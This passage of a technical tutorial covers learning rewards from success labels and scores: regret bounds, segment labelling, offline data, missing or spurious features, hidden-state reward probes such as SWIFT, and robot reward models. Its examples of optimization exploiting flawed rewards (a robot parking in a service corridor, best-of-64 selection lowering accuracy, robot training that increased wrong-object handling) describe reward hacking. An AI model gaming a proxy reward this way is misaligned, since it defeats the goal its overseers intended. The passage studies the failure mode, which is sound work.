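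Optimism works because, with high probability, the best policy's optimistic value is at least its true value. The learner picks a policy whose optimistic value is at least as high, so that policy's true shortfall can't be much larger than its bonuses. If the bonuses are large, the trajectory provides information that shrinks them. Over N trajectories, the squared uncertainties add up to about log N, so the uncertainties add up to about √N.

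The learner has to be optimistic about the reward as well as the environment. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) construct a case in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* where a learner fits a reward, explores as if it were correct, and gets stuck in behaviour that never reveals that the reward is wrong.

### The √N bound and the constant κ

Chatterji and colleagues prove that regret is at most of order C√N, apart from logarithmic factors and a term that doesn't grow with N. Halving the average shortfall therefore takes four times as many trips. C is polynomial in the number of steps, states and actions. Learning from labels contributes √(κK)·(K³ + B^(3/2)) to C, where B is a known upper limit on the length of the weight vector.

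κ is the largest value of 1/σ′(w·Φ(τ)) over all trajectories and all weight vectors of length at most B. The features are scaled so that Φ(τ) has length at most 1. The total then lies between −B and B, and κ can be as large as e^B + 2 + e^(−B). This is about 5 for B = 1, 150 for B = 5 and 22,000 for B = 10.

κ is larger for a more consistent judge, because consistency lengthens the weight vector. Consistency makes labels more informative only near the threshold. Far from the threshold, it makes the outcome even more certain, so the label reveals less, and κ describes this worst case.

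The factor √κ may also overstate the difficulty of maximizing the success rate. An improvement from 9.5 to 10 is almost impossible to detect, but it adds only 0.003 percentage points to the success rate. The proof also uses the worst slope for every trajectory, and Chatterji and colleagues don't give a lower bound showing that the factor is necessary.

### What makes planning efficient

Step 3 can take an impractical amount of computation, because a trajectory's uncertainty isn't a sum over its steps and the best policy may depend on the history. The learner also can't simply aim for the most uncertain feature counts, since constructing a trajectory with given counts is hard in general.

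Chatterji and colleagues give an efficient version of the algorithm under three extra assumptions. First, a trajectory's feature vector is the sum of its steps' feature vectors. Second, for every direction in feature space, some policy has an average feature count of at least ω in that direction. Third, feature vectors from different steps are orthogonal. The algorithm can then replace the trajectory's uncertainty with the sum of its steps' uncertainties, which is at least as large, and plan with running totals.

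To make sure this larger bonus works, the learner follows a purely exploratory policy on trip t with probability 1/t^(1/3). This raises the regret from order √N to order N^(2/3). For N = 1,000,000 trips, √N is 1,000 and N^(2/3) is 10,000.

The delivery robot example violates the orthogonality assumption. A near-collision at step 3 and one at step 7 add to the same feature, so their feature vectors are parallel. For the assumption to hold, each step would have to have its own near-collision feature with its own weight.

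Du and colleagues avoid these restrictions because they maximize total reward instead of the success probability. Their algorithm is efficient, and its regret, measured in total reward, is of order √N.

### Scores have no flat ends

If the judge gives a noisy total reward instead of a yes or no, the exponential factor disappears. In the model of Efroni and colleagues, each step has a random reward between 0 and 1, and the learner sees only the sum. An extra 0.5 at one step raises the expected score by 0.5, whatever the total is. The variance of a 20-step score is at most 5, so the test from the beginning of this section would need at most about 310 trips of each kind. Scores are therefore no better than labels near the threshold, but they remain useful far from it.

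The factors multiplying √N in their regret bounds are polynomial in the number of steps, states and actions. The optimistic version has to solve a problem before each trajectory that is NP-hard in general, so they also analyse a version that adds Gaussian noise to the fitted reward and then plans as usual. When the environment is known, the second version's bound is larger by a factor of the square root of the number of state-action pairs.

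### Labelling segments

A person could also divide each trajectory of H steps into m equal segments and label every segment. Du and colleagues analyse this for problems with a separate reward for each state-action pair, and Liu and colleagues extend the analysis to linear features. Each segment gets a success label with probability σ(w·Φ(segment)). If no step's reward exceeds r_max in absolute value, a segment's total reward is at most H·r_max/m.

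At that extreme, the slope of the logistic curve is about e^(−H·r_max/m). Estimation error grows with one over the square root of the slope, which gives the factor

exp(H·r_max/(2m))

in both papers' regret bounds. Liu and colleagues also prove a lower bound. For any algorithm, there is a problem on which its expected regret is at least of order exp(H·r_max/(2m))·K√(mN), provided that r_max is at least 0.5 and N is large enough.

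Let H = 20 and r_max = 0.5, as in the first example. If regret is proportional to the lower bound, we can also compare how many trips and labels it takes to reach the same average shortfall. The last two columns show these numbers as multiples of the numbers for five segments.

| Segments | exp(H·r_max/(2m)) | Times √m | Trips needed | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 148 | 148 | 596 | 119 |
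| 2 | 12.2 | 17.2 | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 6.1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 5.2 | 0.74 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 1.3 | 5.7 | 0.89 | 3.6 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few cuts. After that, the √m term starts to matter, because shorter segments have smaller reward differences but their labels are about as noisy. Using ten segments minimizes the number of trips needed, and using five minimizes the number of labels.

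To see why no algorithm can avoid the exponential factor, suppose the robot has two actions that earn 0.5 and 0.485 per step. Always using the better one gives a total of 10, and always using the other gives 9.7. With one label per trip, we expect 0.45 failures in 10,000 trips with the better action and 0.61 with the worse one, so the labels almost never distinguish them. With five segments per trip, we expect about 5,960 failed segments out of 50,000 with the better action and 6,280 with the worse one, a difference of about three standard deviations.

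For their proof, Liu and colleagues construct a problem with K − 1 such choices, all with totals near the top of the curve. They make the differences just small enough that N trips can't reliably reveal them, but large enough that wrong guesses noticeably reduce the reward earned. In the example with one label per trip and two features, the bound applies once there are about 3,300 trips. Du and colleagues had already proved a similar lower bound with a slightly smaller exponent.

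Segments of unequal length give a worse upper bound, because a segment of ℓ steps contributes about e^(ℓ·r_max) and long segments dominate. In the example, the slope-dependent factor is 4.4 times as large with segments of 2, 2, 2 and 14 steps as with four segments of 5 steps. Liu and colleagues leave open whether a better algorithm could benefit from well-chosen cuts.

### Why segments barely help with sums

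Both papers find that when the feedback is a noisy sum of rewards, the number of segments hardly affects regret. For linear features, the upper and lower bounds are of order K√(HN) for any number of segments m. If each step adds independent noise with variance 1, the noise in a single score for a 20-step trip has variance 20. If the trip is split into five equal segments, the noise in each score has variance 4, and the noise in their sum still has variance 20. The segment scores show more about where the reward came from, but regret depends only on how well the learner can predict the total for a whole trip.

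This result assumes that noise builds up independently from step to step. If a person's error on any recording is instead about a tenth of the range of possible scores for that recording, a score for a whole trip is noisier than the sum of its segment scores, and cutting the trip into segments would help.

### What the simulations show

In simulations by Du and colleagues with 100 steps, r_max = 0.5 and 30,000 trips, regret under binary labels rose sharply as the number of segments fell from 20 to 1. This supports the claim that regret grows with fewer segments, but it can't confirm that the growth is exponential, because the exponential factor for one segment is e^25, or about 72 billion, while regret in this experiment can't exceed 3 million.

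Liu and colleagues used 24 steps and r_max = 0.1, so the factor is only 3.3 for one segment. Multiplied by √m, it is lowest at two or three segments and reaches 5.1 at 24. Yet they report that regret fell substantially as the number of segments rose. One possible reason is that their algorithm adds less random noise to the weights when segments are shorter, so it may have wasted fewer trips on exploration. With sums as feedback, regret changed little in either paper's experiments.

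### Advice for collecting labels

These bounds suggest checking how predictable the labels are before cutting recordings into segments. Whole-trip labels are informative if similar trips often get different labels, but shorter segments should help if nearly every trip succeeds or nearly every trip fails. An overall success rate of 50% does not establish that the labels are informative, since it could come from equal numbers of obvious successes and obvious failures.

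A stricter definition of success can help even more than labelling segments. The models of Du, Liu and their colleagues have no threshold b, so a total of zero always means a 50% chance of success. Suppose the judge of the two actions above used a stricter standard, under which a total of 9.85 had a 50% chance. With 10,000 whole-trip labels for each action, we would expect about 5,370 successes with the better action and 4,630 with the worse one. This difference is far clearer than the one from five segments, but it assumes that the judge can apply the stricter standard without becoming noisier. The learner would also have to fit a separate b for each standard.

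The bounds measure the number of trips, not the judge's time. Labelling five segments of a trip may take little longer than labelling the whole trip if most of the time goes to watching the recording, but much longer if each verdict needs thought. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) describes labelling every k-th step as a middle ground, since labelling every step requires an expert to evaluate each one.

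Some segments can't be meaningfully labelled as a success or failure. The delivery robot arrives only in the last segment, so the other four can't succeed in the same sense as the whole trip. A judge who has to label them anyway will probably go by whether the trip seems to be going well, which is a prediction about the rest of the trip rather than an assessment of the segment's own reward.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that a policy's advantage function, which measures how much better an action is than what the policy would do on average, can serve as a reward for each step. Using the expected future reward instead can lead to a worse policy. By analogy, it is safer to ask "did this segment improve the robot's prospects?" than "do the robot's prospects look good?". Even then, the answers may not be a linear function of the chosen features.

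### Labels on a fixed set of recordings

A learner working from an archive can't try the behaviour it is uncertain about, so the usual remedy is pessimism, which subtracts the uncertainty instead of adding it. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains the advantage for a choice among several options. A learner that trusts its point estimates can lose as much as the largest error on any option, while a pessimistic learner's loss depends only on the uncertainty about the best one. In the delivery robot example, a pessimistic learner would mark down the trip with three near-collisions and no arrival, which looked attractive under optimism.

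Jia and colleagues prove that when each recording comes with its total reward, good coverage of individual state-action pairs is enough, so the archive doesn't need to contain every useful sequence of actions. Suppose the recorded robot chose between two actions at random at each of 20 steps. Any particular sequence has a probability of about one in a million, but each action appears at each step in about half of the recordings. Jia and colleagues fit a reward to the totals by least squares and use it to fill in the missing step rewards. This requires no more data than learning from step rewards, apart from factors polynomial in H.

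Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, calculate more precisely how many trajectories are needed when each has only one label. Their algorithm searches for a reward that fits the labels but makes the current policy look as bad as possible compared with the recorded behaviour, then improves the policy. For trajectories of H steps, with rewards between 0 and 1 at each step and good coverage, it needs about H⁴/ε² trajectories to get within ε of the best total reward, and no method can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. The known lower bound when the reward at each step is observed is H³/ε², so for 20 steps the difference is a factor of 20.

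This extra factor of H is consistent with the finding that segments barely matter for sums, because Ren and Xie allow noisier labels. They require only that the label lie between 0 and H and equal the total reward on average. A label of H for success and 0 for failure qualifies if the probability of success is the total reward divided by H. Such a label can have a variance of H²/4, while independent noise between 0 and 1 at each step gives the sum a variance of at most H/4.

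Ren and Xie's results don't directly cover success labels with a logistic probability. Their closest result is a guarantee for logistic comparisons between two trajectories, which has the same dependence on H except for constants that describe the comparison curve. They treat that curve as fixed, so the constants probably include the effect of its flat ends.

They also show that outcome labels can reveal very little when a trip succeeds only if every step is right. An archive of random behaviour then contains almost no successes, and the failures reveal almost nothing about which steps were wrong. For 20 steps, any learner needs more than 260,000 trajectories to guarantee an expected success rate within one eighth of the best, even though a linear score with one point for each correct step and a threshold just below 20 reproduces the labels exactly.

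Nonlinear step rewards can cause a similar problem even when the learner chooses its own behaviour. Chen and colleagues construct a two-step task in which each step's reward is a nonlinear function of a weighted sum of d features. About d²/ε² trajectories are enough if the learner sees the reward after each step, but the number needed grows exponentially with d if it sees only the total, even when it already knows how the environment works.

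## Where the features come from and what happens when they are wrong

So far, an engineer has supplied the right features and the learner has only had to find the weights. Suppose the engineer had not thought to count near-collisions. Each of the six trips would then have a single feature, its number of arrivals, and the learner could not tell S1, S2, S3, F1 and F3 apart.

Three of the five trips with an arrival succeeded, so logistic regression gives every such trip a 60% chance of success. F2, the failure without an arrival, drives w₁ up and b down without limit. The learned reward is higher for trips that arrive, whatever happens on the way.

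Replacing the labels with scores doesn't solve the problem. If the judge scores the trips with the weights (10, −3), least squares on arrivals alone gives w₁ = 10 − 3 × 1.2 = 6.4, because the trips that arrived had 1.2 near-collisions on average. In general, least squares adds the missing feature's effect to each recorded feature's weight, in proportion to how much the missing feature tends to rise with the recorded one.

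Both numbers are correct for the average recorded arrival, but they stop being correct when the robot changes its behaviour. Suppose a planner can choose between a quiet route and a crowded lobby with five near-collisions. The learned reward is 6.4 for each, while the judge would give the quiet route 10 and the lobby −5. If the planner has a slight reason to save time, it will choose the lobby whenever that is quicker. More recordings of the same kind would make the estimate of 6.4 more precise without bringing it closer to either true value.

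In this case, trips with identical feature counts have different labels, which is at least a warning sign that either the judge is inconsistent or the list of features is incomplete. Asking the judge to label some recordings twice would help show which. If the second labels agree with the first, the judge is probably responding to something that the features don't measure.

### A feature that only accompanies success

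The warning sign disappears if another feature happens to match the labels. Suppose the engineer recorded how many minutes the robot spent in a service corridor that people rarely use.

| Trip | Label | Arrivals | Near-collisions | Corridor minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 and S3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| S2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| F1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| F2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| F3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

With only arrivals and corridor minutes as features, the maximum-margin weights are (0, 1). They classify all six trips correctly but give arrivals no value. A planner using these weights with half an hour available would send the robot into the corridor and leave it there. A penalty on the weights barely helps. At λ = 1, an arrival is worth about as much as four seconds in the corridor.

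Adding near-collisions back to the list doesn't fix this either. The maximum-margin weights become (0, −0.4, 0.8), so the planner would still park the robot. The correct direction, (2, −1, 0), has a smaller margin but also separates the six trips, so the labels alone are no reason to prefer either one.

The error is invisible in the recordings because long stays in the corridor always went with considerate deliveries. But a planner searches for the highest score among everything the robot could do, including trips unlike the recorded ones, and the highest-scoring trips are likely to be ones where the robot spends a long time in the corridor without succeeding.

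The planner's mistake is still useful data. Someone who watches the robot wait in the corridor for 30 minutes can label that trip a failure and fit the weights again.

| Features in the list | Weights before the new label | Weights after it |
|---|---|---|
| Arrivals, corridor minutes | (0, 1) | (29, 1) |
| Arrivals, near-collisions, corridor minutes | (0, −0.4, 0.8) | (4, −2, 0) |

With all three features, one new label is enough to recover the direction (2, −1) and remove the misleading corridor weight from the reward. If near-collisions aren't measured, the new label can't make up for the missing feature, and the robot would deliver only after spending as long as possible in the corridor.

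### Teaching the robot a feature

One remedy is to have a person teach the missing feature directly. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot arm carrying a cup near a laptop. The person wants the cup kept away from the laptop, but from a single demonstration the robot could also conclude that the person wants the cup upright or likes curved movements.

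Their method uses feature traces. To teach distance from the laptop, the person starts with the arm directly above it and moves the arm away. The robot assumes that the feature never increases along the trace, so φ(sᵢ) ≥ φ(sⱼ) whenever state sᵢ comes before sⱼ. A trace of 20 states gives 190 such comparisons. By default, the robot also assumes that every trace starts at the feature's highest value. Bobu and colleagues chose traces instead of asking for a number at each state because people are unreliable at giving precise numbers and the robot would need many of them.

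Once the robot has learned the feature, it adds it to the list and fits the reward as usual. In tests with a physical seven-jointed arm, the learned features closely resembled the true ones. When only part of the feature list was missing, the reward generalized better than one that a neural network learned directly from raw states. When people had to teach every feature from scratch, the method still did better than the network most of the time, but the results were less clear with features taught by novices. The novices used a simulated arm online because of the pandemic, which probably made their traces worse.

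Someone could teach the delivery robot a feature for closeness by steering it from right beside a person to the far side of the room, and repeating this from several directions. The labels on the six trips would then be enough to learn that closeness is bad. But the teacher has to know which feature is missing, and in the corridor example, nothing in the fit would give anyone a reason to teach one.

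### Learning an extra feature from comparisons

Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, don't require anyone to name the missing feature. They keep the engineer's features and add one that a small neural network computes:

r(s) = w_hc·φ_hc(s) + w_nn φ_nn(s).

Here φ_hc contains the hand-coded features and φ_nn is the network's output. The total reward for a trajectory is still w·Φ(τ), but training now changes part of Φ as well as w. Training uses comparisons between pairs of trajectories and the logistic loss for rankings.

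They tested this on a driving simulator with four hand-coded features: staying in lane, keeping speed, heading straight and avoiding collisions. Fifteen licensed drivers each compared 100 pairs of trajectories for training and validation, and another 75 pairs for testing. The extra feature improved the accuracy of predicted choices by 2% to 21% for 14 of the drivers. The exception was the driver whose choices the hand-coded features already predicted best.

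The network's inputs were the car's position across the road, its heading, its speed and its distance from the other car, so it could learn new functions of these measurements but could not use information they left out. A second learned feature was redundant. For one driver, the learned feature peaked sharply when the car pointed straight down the road, so it had partly refined a hand-coded feature rather than found something new.

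### Features from inside a language model

Both of these methods build features one or a few at a time. Newer methods often take them from a large neural network trained for another purpose. *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) takes them from a language model that solves problems. Its method, SWIFT, scores several of the model's solutions and returns the one with the highest score.

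The setting closely resembles the delivery robot's. A trajectory is one written solution, and its steps are tokens, the word fragments that the model produces one by one. A program labels the whole solution correct or incorrect by comparing its final answer with a reference answer. The features are the model's hidden states, the numbers that each layer computes while the model writes a token.

SWIFT joins the hidden states of all layers at token t into one vector, hₜ. For Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from 2024, hₜ has about 135,000 entries. Two linear maps turn it into a reward rₜ and a raw gate value, which σ then converts to a gate gₜ between 0 and 1:

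rₜ = w·hₜ + c

gₜ = σ(v·hₜ + d)

R = Σₜ gₜrₜ / Σₜ gₜ.

A tiny constant prevents division by zero. Guo and colleagues fit w, v, c and d by minimizing the cross-entropy loss, with R replacing w·Φ(τ) + b. The two weight vectors have 135,000 entries each, so the model has about 270,000 parameters.

If every gate had the same value, R would be the average token reward, w·h̄ + c, where h̄ is the average hidden state. This is a linear reward on features divided by the length of the solution. But the gates also depend on the hidden states. Each token's reward is multiplied by its gate, and the total is divided by the sum of the gates, so R is not linear in the features. Suppose a solution has two tokens with rewards 2 and −1. With equal gates, R is 0.5. With gates of 0.9 and 0.1 it is 1.7, and with gates of 0.1 and 0.9 it is −0.7, so the sum of the token rewards isn't enough to determine R.

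The gate also makes the fitting problem non-convex. With 48,000 labelled solutions per dataset and 135,000 features, even a linear classifier could probably fit random labels perfectly. Guo and colleagues therefore hold out a fifth of the training data and stop training when the held-out loss hasn't improved for three passes through the rest.

### How well the borrowed features work

Before building SWIFT, Guo and colleagues checked whether the hidden states contain a linear signal of correctness. They averaged the hidden states over each of Llama-3.1-8B's solutions to 3,000 problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems. They then reduced the averages to 50 dimensions and fitted a linear classifier, which predicted correctness on held-out data with about 80% accuracy at every layer.

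That figure could be a misleading guide to choosing solutions. A classifier that could only tell easy problems from hard ones would also predict correctness fairly well, because most solutions to easy problems are right, but it would be useless for choosing among solutions to the same problem. The main experiment is a better test because each comparison is between solutions to the same problem.

The table shows the percentage of 500 MATH problems answered correctly when a method picks from 4, 16 or 64 solutions by Llama-3.1-8B. A single solution is correct 47.2% of the time.

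| Method | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWIFT | 55.4 | 59.4 | 62.6 |
| SWIFT without the gate | 54.2 | 56.2 | 57.6 |
| Skywork, best rival at 64 | 52.2 | 52.4 | 53.4 |
| Eurus, fine-tuned on the same solutions | 51.8 | 53.0 | 50.2 |

With 500 problems, each figure has a standard error of about two percentage points, so the nine-point lead at 64 solutions is unlikely to be luck. The advantage also doesn't come only from training on this model's solutions, since the fine-tuned rival was trained on them too. On GSM8K, a set of easier word problems, SWIFT had no clear lead with the same model and scored 90.6% against 91.0% for the fine-tuned rival.

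The models SWIFT is compared with are separate language models that have about 7 to 13 billion parameters and read the text of a solution. SWIFT has less than 0.005% as many parameters, but the comparison slightly favors it because its features come from a model with 8 billion parameters. Those features require no extra computation when that model has just written the solution.

The choice of loss mattered less than the choice of features. Cross-entropy averaged 57.5% on MATH across three language models and the three solution counts. A loss on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions, like the one for rankings, averaged 57.0%, and hinge loss averaged 56.8%. Two losses computed over a whole set of solutions together averaged 55.1% and 54.4%. All five beat the best competing method, which averaged 52.9%.

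There is much less evidence on transfer. Guo and colleagues trained and tested SWIFT on the same dataset and the same language model each time, and they state that every language model needs its own version. Entry 70,000 of a hidden state has no counterpart in a different network. Burchfiel and colleagues could transfer a learned reward from one robot to another because a near-collision means the same thing on any robot. SWIFT still works with fewer features, as using 4 of the 33 layers lowered its average on three mathematics datasets by only 0.1 points.

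Liang, Li and colleagues report a similar signal in *Your Reasoning Model is Secretly a Reward Model*, where they find measurable geometric differences between the hidden states of correct and incorrect solutions. They argue that a solution's style can sway methods that read only its text.

### More choice can make a bad score worse

Picking the highest-scoring of 64 solutions is a mild form of optimization, and it can expose errors in the scorer just as planning did for the robot that parked in the corridor. Suppose 1% of a model's solutions are wrong but contain something that the scorer rates above everything else. A random set of 64 solutions will include at least one of these 47% of the time, and one of them will then be picked.

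The results of Guo and colleagues include a real case, in which they used Math-Shepherd, one of the rival reward models, to choose among GSM8K solutions by the smaller Llama-3.2-3B. Accuracy fell from 54.8% with 4 solutions to 49.8% with 16 and 43.4% with 64. A single solution, taken without using the reward model, would have been right 53.0% of the time, more often than one chosen from 16 or 64.

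SWIFT didn't fail this way in these tests, but choosing among 64 ordinary solutions is a much less severe test of the score than training a model to maximize it. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) describes a safer use in training. The reward still comes from checking the answer, while a small probe predicts the expected reward from the hidden states. The training program uses this prediction as a baseline to reduce noise.

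### Right answers for wrong reasons

SWIFT's labels depend only on the final answer, so a solution with faulty reasoning counts as a success if its answer is correct. In one of its test problems, a ship takes 240 seconds to pass through a 750-metre channel and 60 seconds to pass the port gates, and the task is to find the ship's length. The language model did not add the ship's length to the distance through the channel, so it got 187.5 metres. It then picked 150 metres as the closest option, although 200 was closer. The solution counted as a failure because the correct option was 250 metres, but the same reasoning would have counted as a success if the correct option had been 150.

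How often a model succeeds by luck depends on the form of the question. Suppose a model reasons soundly on 40% of attempts and guesses on the rest. With five options, 12% of all attempts succeed by luck, which is 23% of the successes. With a yes-or-no question, luck accounts for 43% of the successes. Lucky answers should be much rarer on MATH, where the model has to write the answer itself.

These errors go in only one direction, unlike those of a careless judge, which go both ways. If luck is unrelated to the features, it mostly makes faulty reasoning look less bad than it is. The problem is worse when a shortcut reliably gives the right answer, because the shortcut then gets as much credit from the labels as a sound argument does.

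The same problem can occur with the delivery robot. Suppose a program labels every arrival a success, including F1 and F3. The maximum-margin weights are then (2, 0), even with both original features in the list, so near-collisions don't lower the reward. Because the labels don't depend on near-collisions, adding features or more labels of the same kind can't fix the problem.

Formatting causes a similar problem. The instructions for the multiple-choice questions told the language model that an answer outside a box would count as incorrect. In the scored solutions that Guo and colleagues show, the largest contributions often come from digits, the word "boxed" and the marker that ends the model's turn. These contributions may partly reflect the model's confidence in its answer. But some of the learned weight could also reward following the format, because only boxed answers were labelled as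 successes.

Someone who only wants the right answer loses little if the chosen solution reached it by luck, but checking a proof or training a model to reason well requires labels on the reasoning. *Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Multi-Step Reasoning by Probing Internal States* (Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues) moves in that direction by using a model's internal states to check individual steps.

### Robot reward models and the shortage of real failures

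Robotics has made the same move from hand-chosen features to large networks. The survey *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, November 2026) reviews 114 methods that use such networks to judge robot behaviour. Some closely resemble SWIFT. SAFE, for example, adds a small trainable part to the frozen network that controls the robot, and learns a running failure score from attempts labelled by outcome. Like SWIFT, it needs refitting for each network it reads. Freeform Preference Learning is closer to feature teaching, since people compare attempts on criteria they name themselves.

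Most of these methods learn mainly from successes. The survey finds that the large datasets recorded from remotely operated robots contain few failures, so they show little about where acceptable behaviour ends. RoboMIND is an exception, with about 5,000 real failures annotated with their causes. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026) also describes failures and recoveries as scarce, and lists collecting them as one of six open challenges.

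Failures are scarce in training collections because people who record demonstrations for imitation have little reason to keep the bad ones. Outside those collections, failures are easy to come by, as Shiarlis and colleagues argue. Liang and colleagues note that platforms which test robot policies already log them in large numbers.

Researchers often make artificial failures instead, by playing videos of successes backwards, cutting them short or pairing them with the wrong instruction. Each method trains the model to make a particular distinction, which may not be the one that separates real failures from successes. For example, a reversed video can show an object rising back into the gripper, whereas in a real drop the object falls out.

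To see what the resulting models reward, Liang and colleagues assembled 1,117 videos of real robots and tested 27 evaluators on them, including general-purpose models. The best evaluators judged whole attempts well. Among attempts at the same task, each of the top three gave its highest final score to the most complete attempt at least three quarters of the time, while a random choice would be right less than half the time. Other evaluators were easy to mislead. Three gave scores typical of success to at least half of the failed attempts in two difficult groups. These were attempts with the right motion but no effect, and attempts that broke the instruction, for example by putting an object in the wrong place.

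Elapsed time is a misleading feature, much like corridor minutes. In a successful demonstration, the task nearly always gets closer to completion over time, so a score that simply rises with time looks right. One common test measures how well the score tracks elapsed time in successful videos. A clock would get a perfect 1.0 on this test without using the video at all. An evaluator called RoboReward scored 0.81 but detected only 4% of the moments when the task was going backwards. Exposing this error requires videos in which the robot drops something or undoes its own work, because successes alone can't reveal it.

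Liang and colleagues conclude that the accuracy a reward needs depends on how hard something optimizes against it. Filtering recordings requires only a good ranking of whole attempts. Training a robot on the reward at every moment is far more demanding, and none of the 27 evaluators met its requirements. Liang and colleagues cite an experiment in which training against a fixed learned reward raised both the success rate and the number of times the robot handled the wrong object.

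Having real failures isn't enough if the learner copies them. In *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared training on successes alone with training on a mix of successes and collisions. The robot collided on 12.3% of simulated trips when trained on successes alone and 14.8% when trained on the mix, but the spread between runs was about three points in each case, so the harm from mixing is uncertain. Their method uses collisions only to estimate how good a situation or action is, and uses only successful trips to guide the choice of actions. They report fewer collisions with no loss of successful trips. They set the reward for arriving and the penalty for a collision in advance, so the experiment concerns how to use failures once the reward is known.

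### What a nonlinear reward gains and loses

Linearity is less restrictive than it looks because we can add features. We saw that if success means arriving with at most one near-collision, no weighted sum of arrivals and near-collisions scores every trip correctly. A linear reward can do so if we add a feature that equals 1 for exactly the successful trips. But someone has to think of that feature, while a nonlinear model might learn it from the labels.

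SWIFT's results help separate these two sources of improvement. On MATH, it raised accuracy over a single solution by 11.8 points with the gate and 9.1 points without it, averaged over the three language models and the three solution counts. A reward that is linear in the average hidden state therefore gave about three quarters of the benefit, which means that most of the useful nonlinearity was already in the language model that computed the features.

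The gate makes planning harder because the value of a step depends on what came before it. A step worth +1 always adds 1 to the total under a linear reward, but under an average it raises the score of a solution that averages 0 and lowers the score of one that averages 2. Two policies with the same feature expectations can also have different average scores, so the argument behind imitation by feature matching no longer holds, and neither does the error bound that Burchfiel and colleagues proved for planning with fitted weights.

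Borrowed features make a reward harder to check, even when it stays linear. An engineer who saw a weight of 0 on arrivals and 1 on corridor minutes would know something was wrong before the robot moved. With 135,000 unnamed features, nobody can spot such a mistake by reading the weights, so someone has to examine how the reward ranks different behaviours, especially those unlike the recordings.
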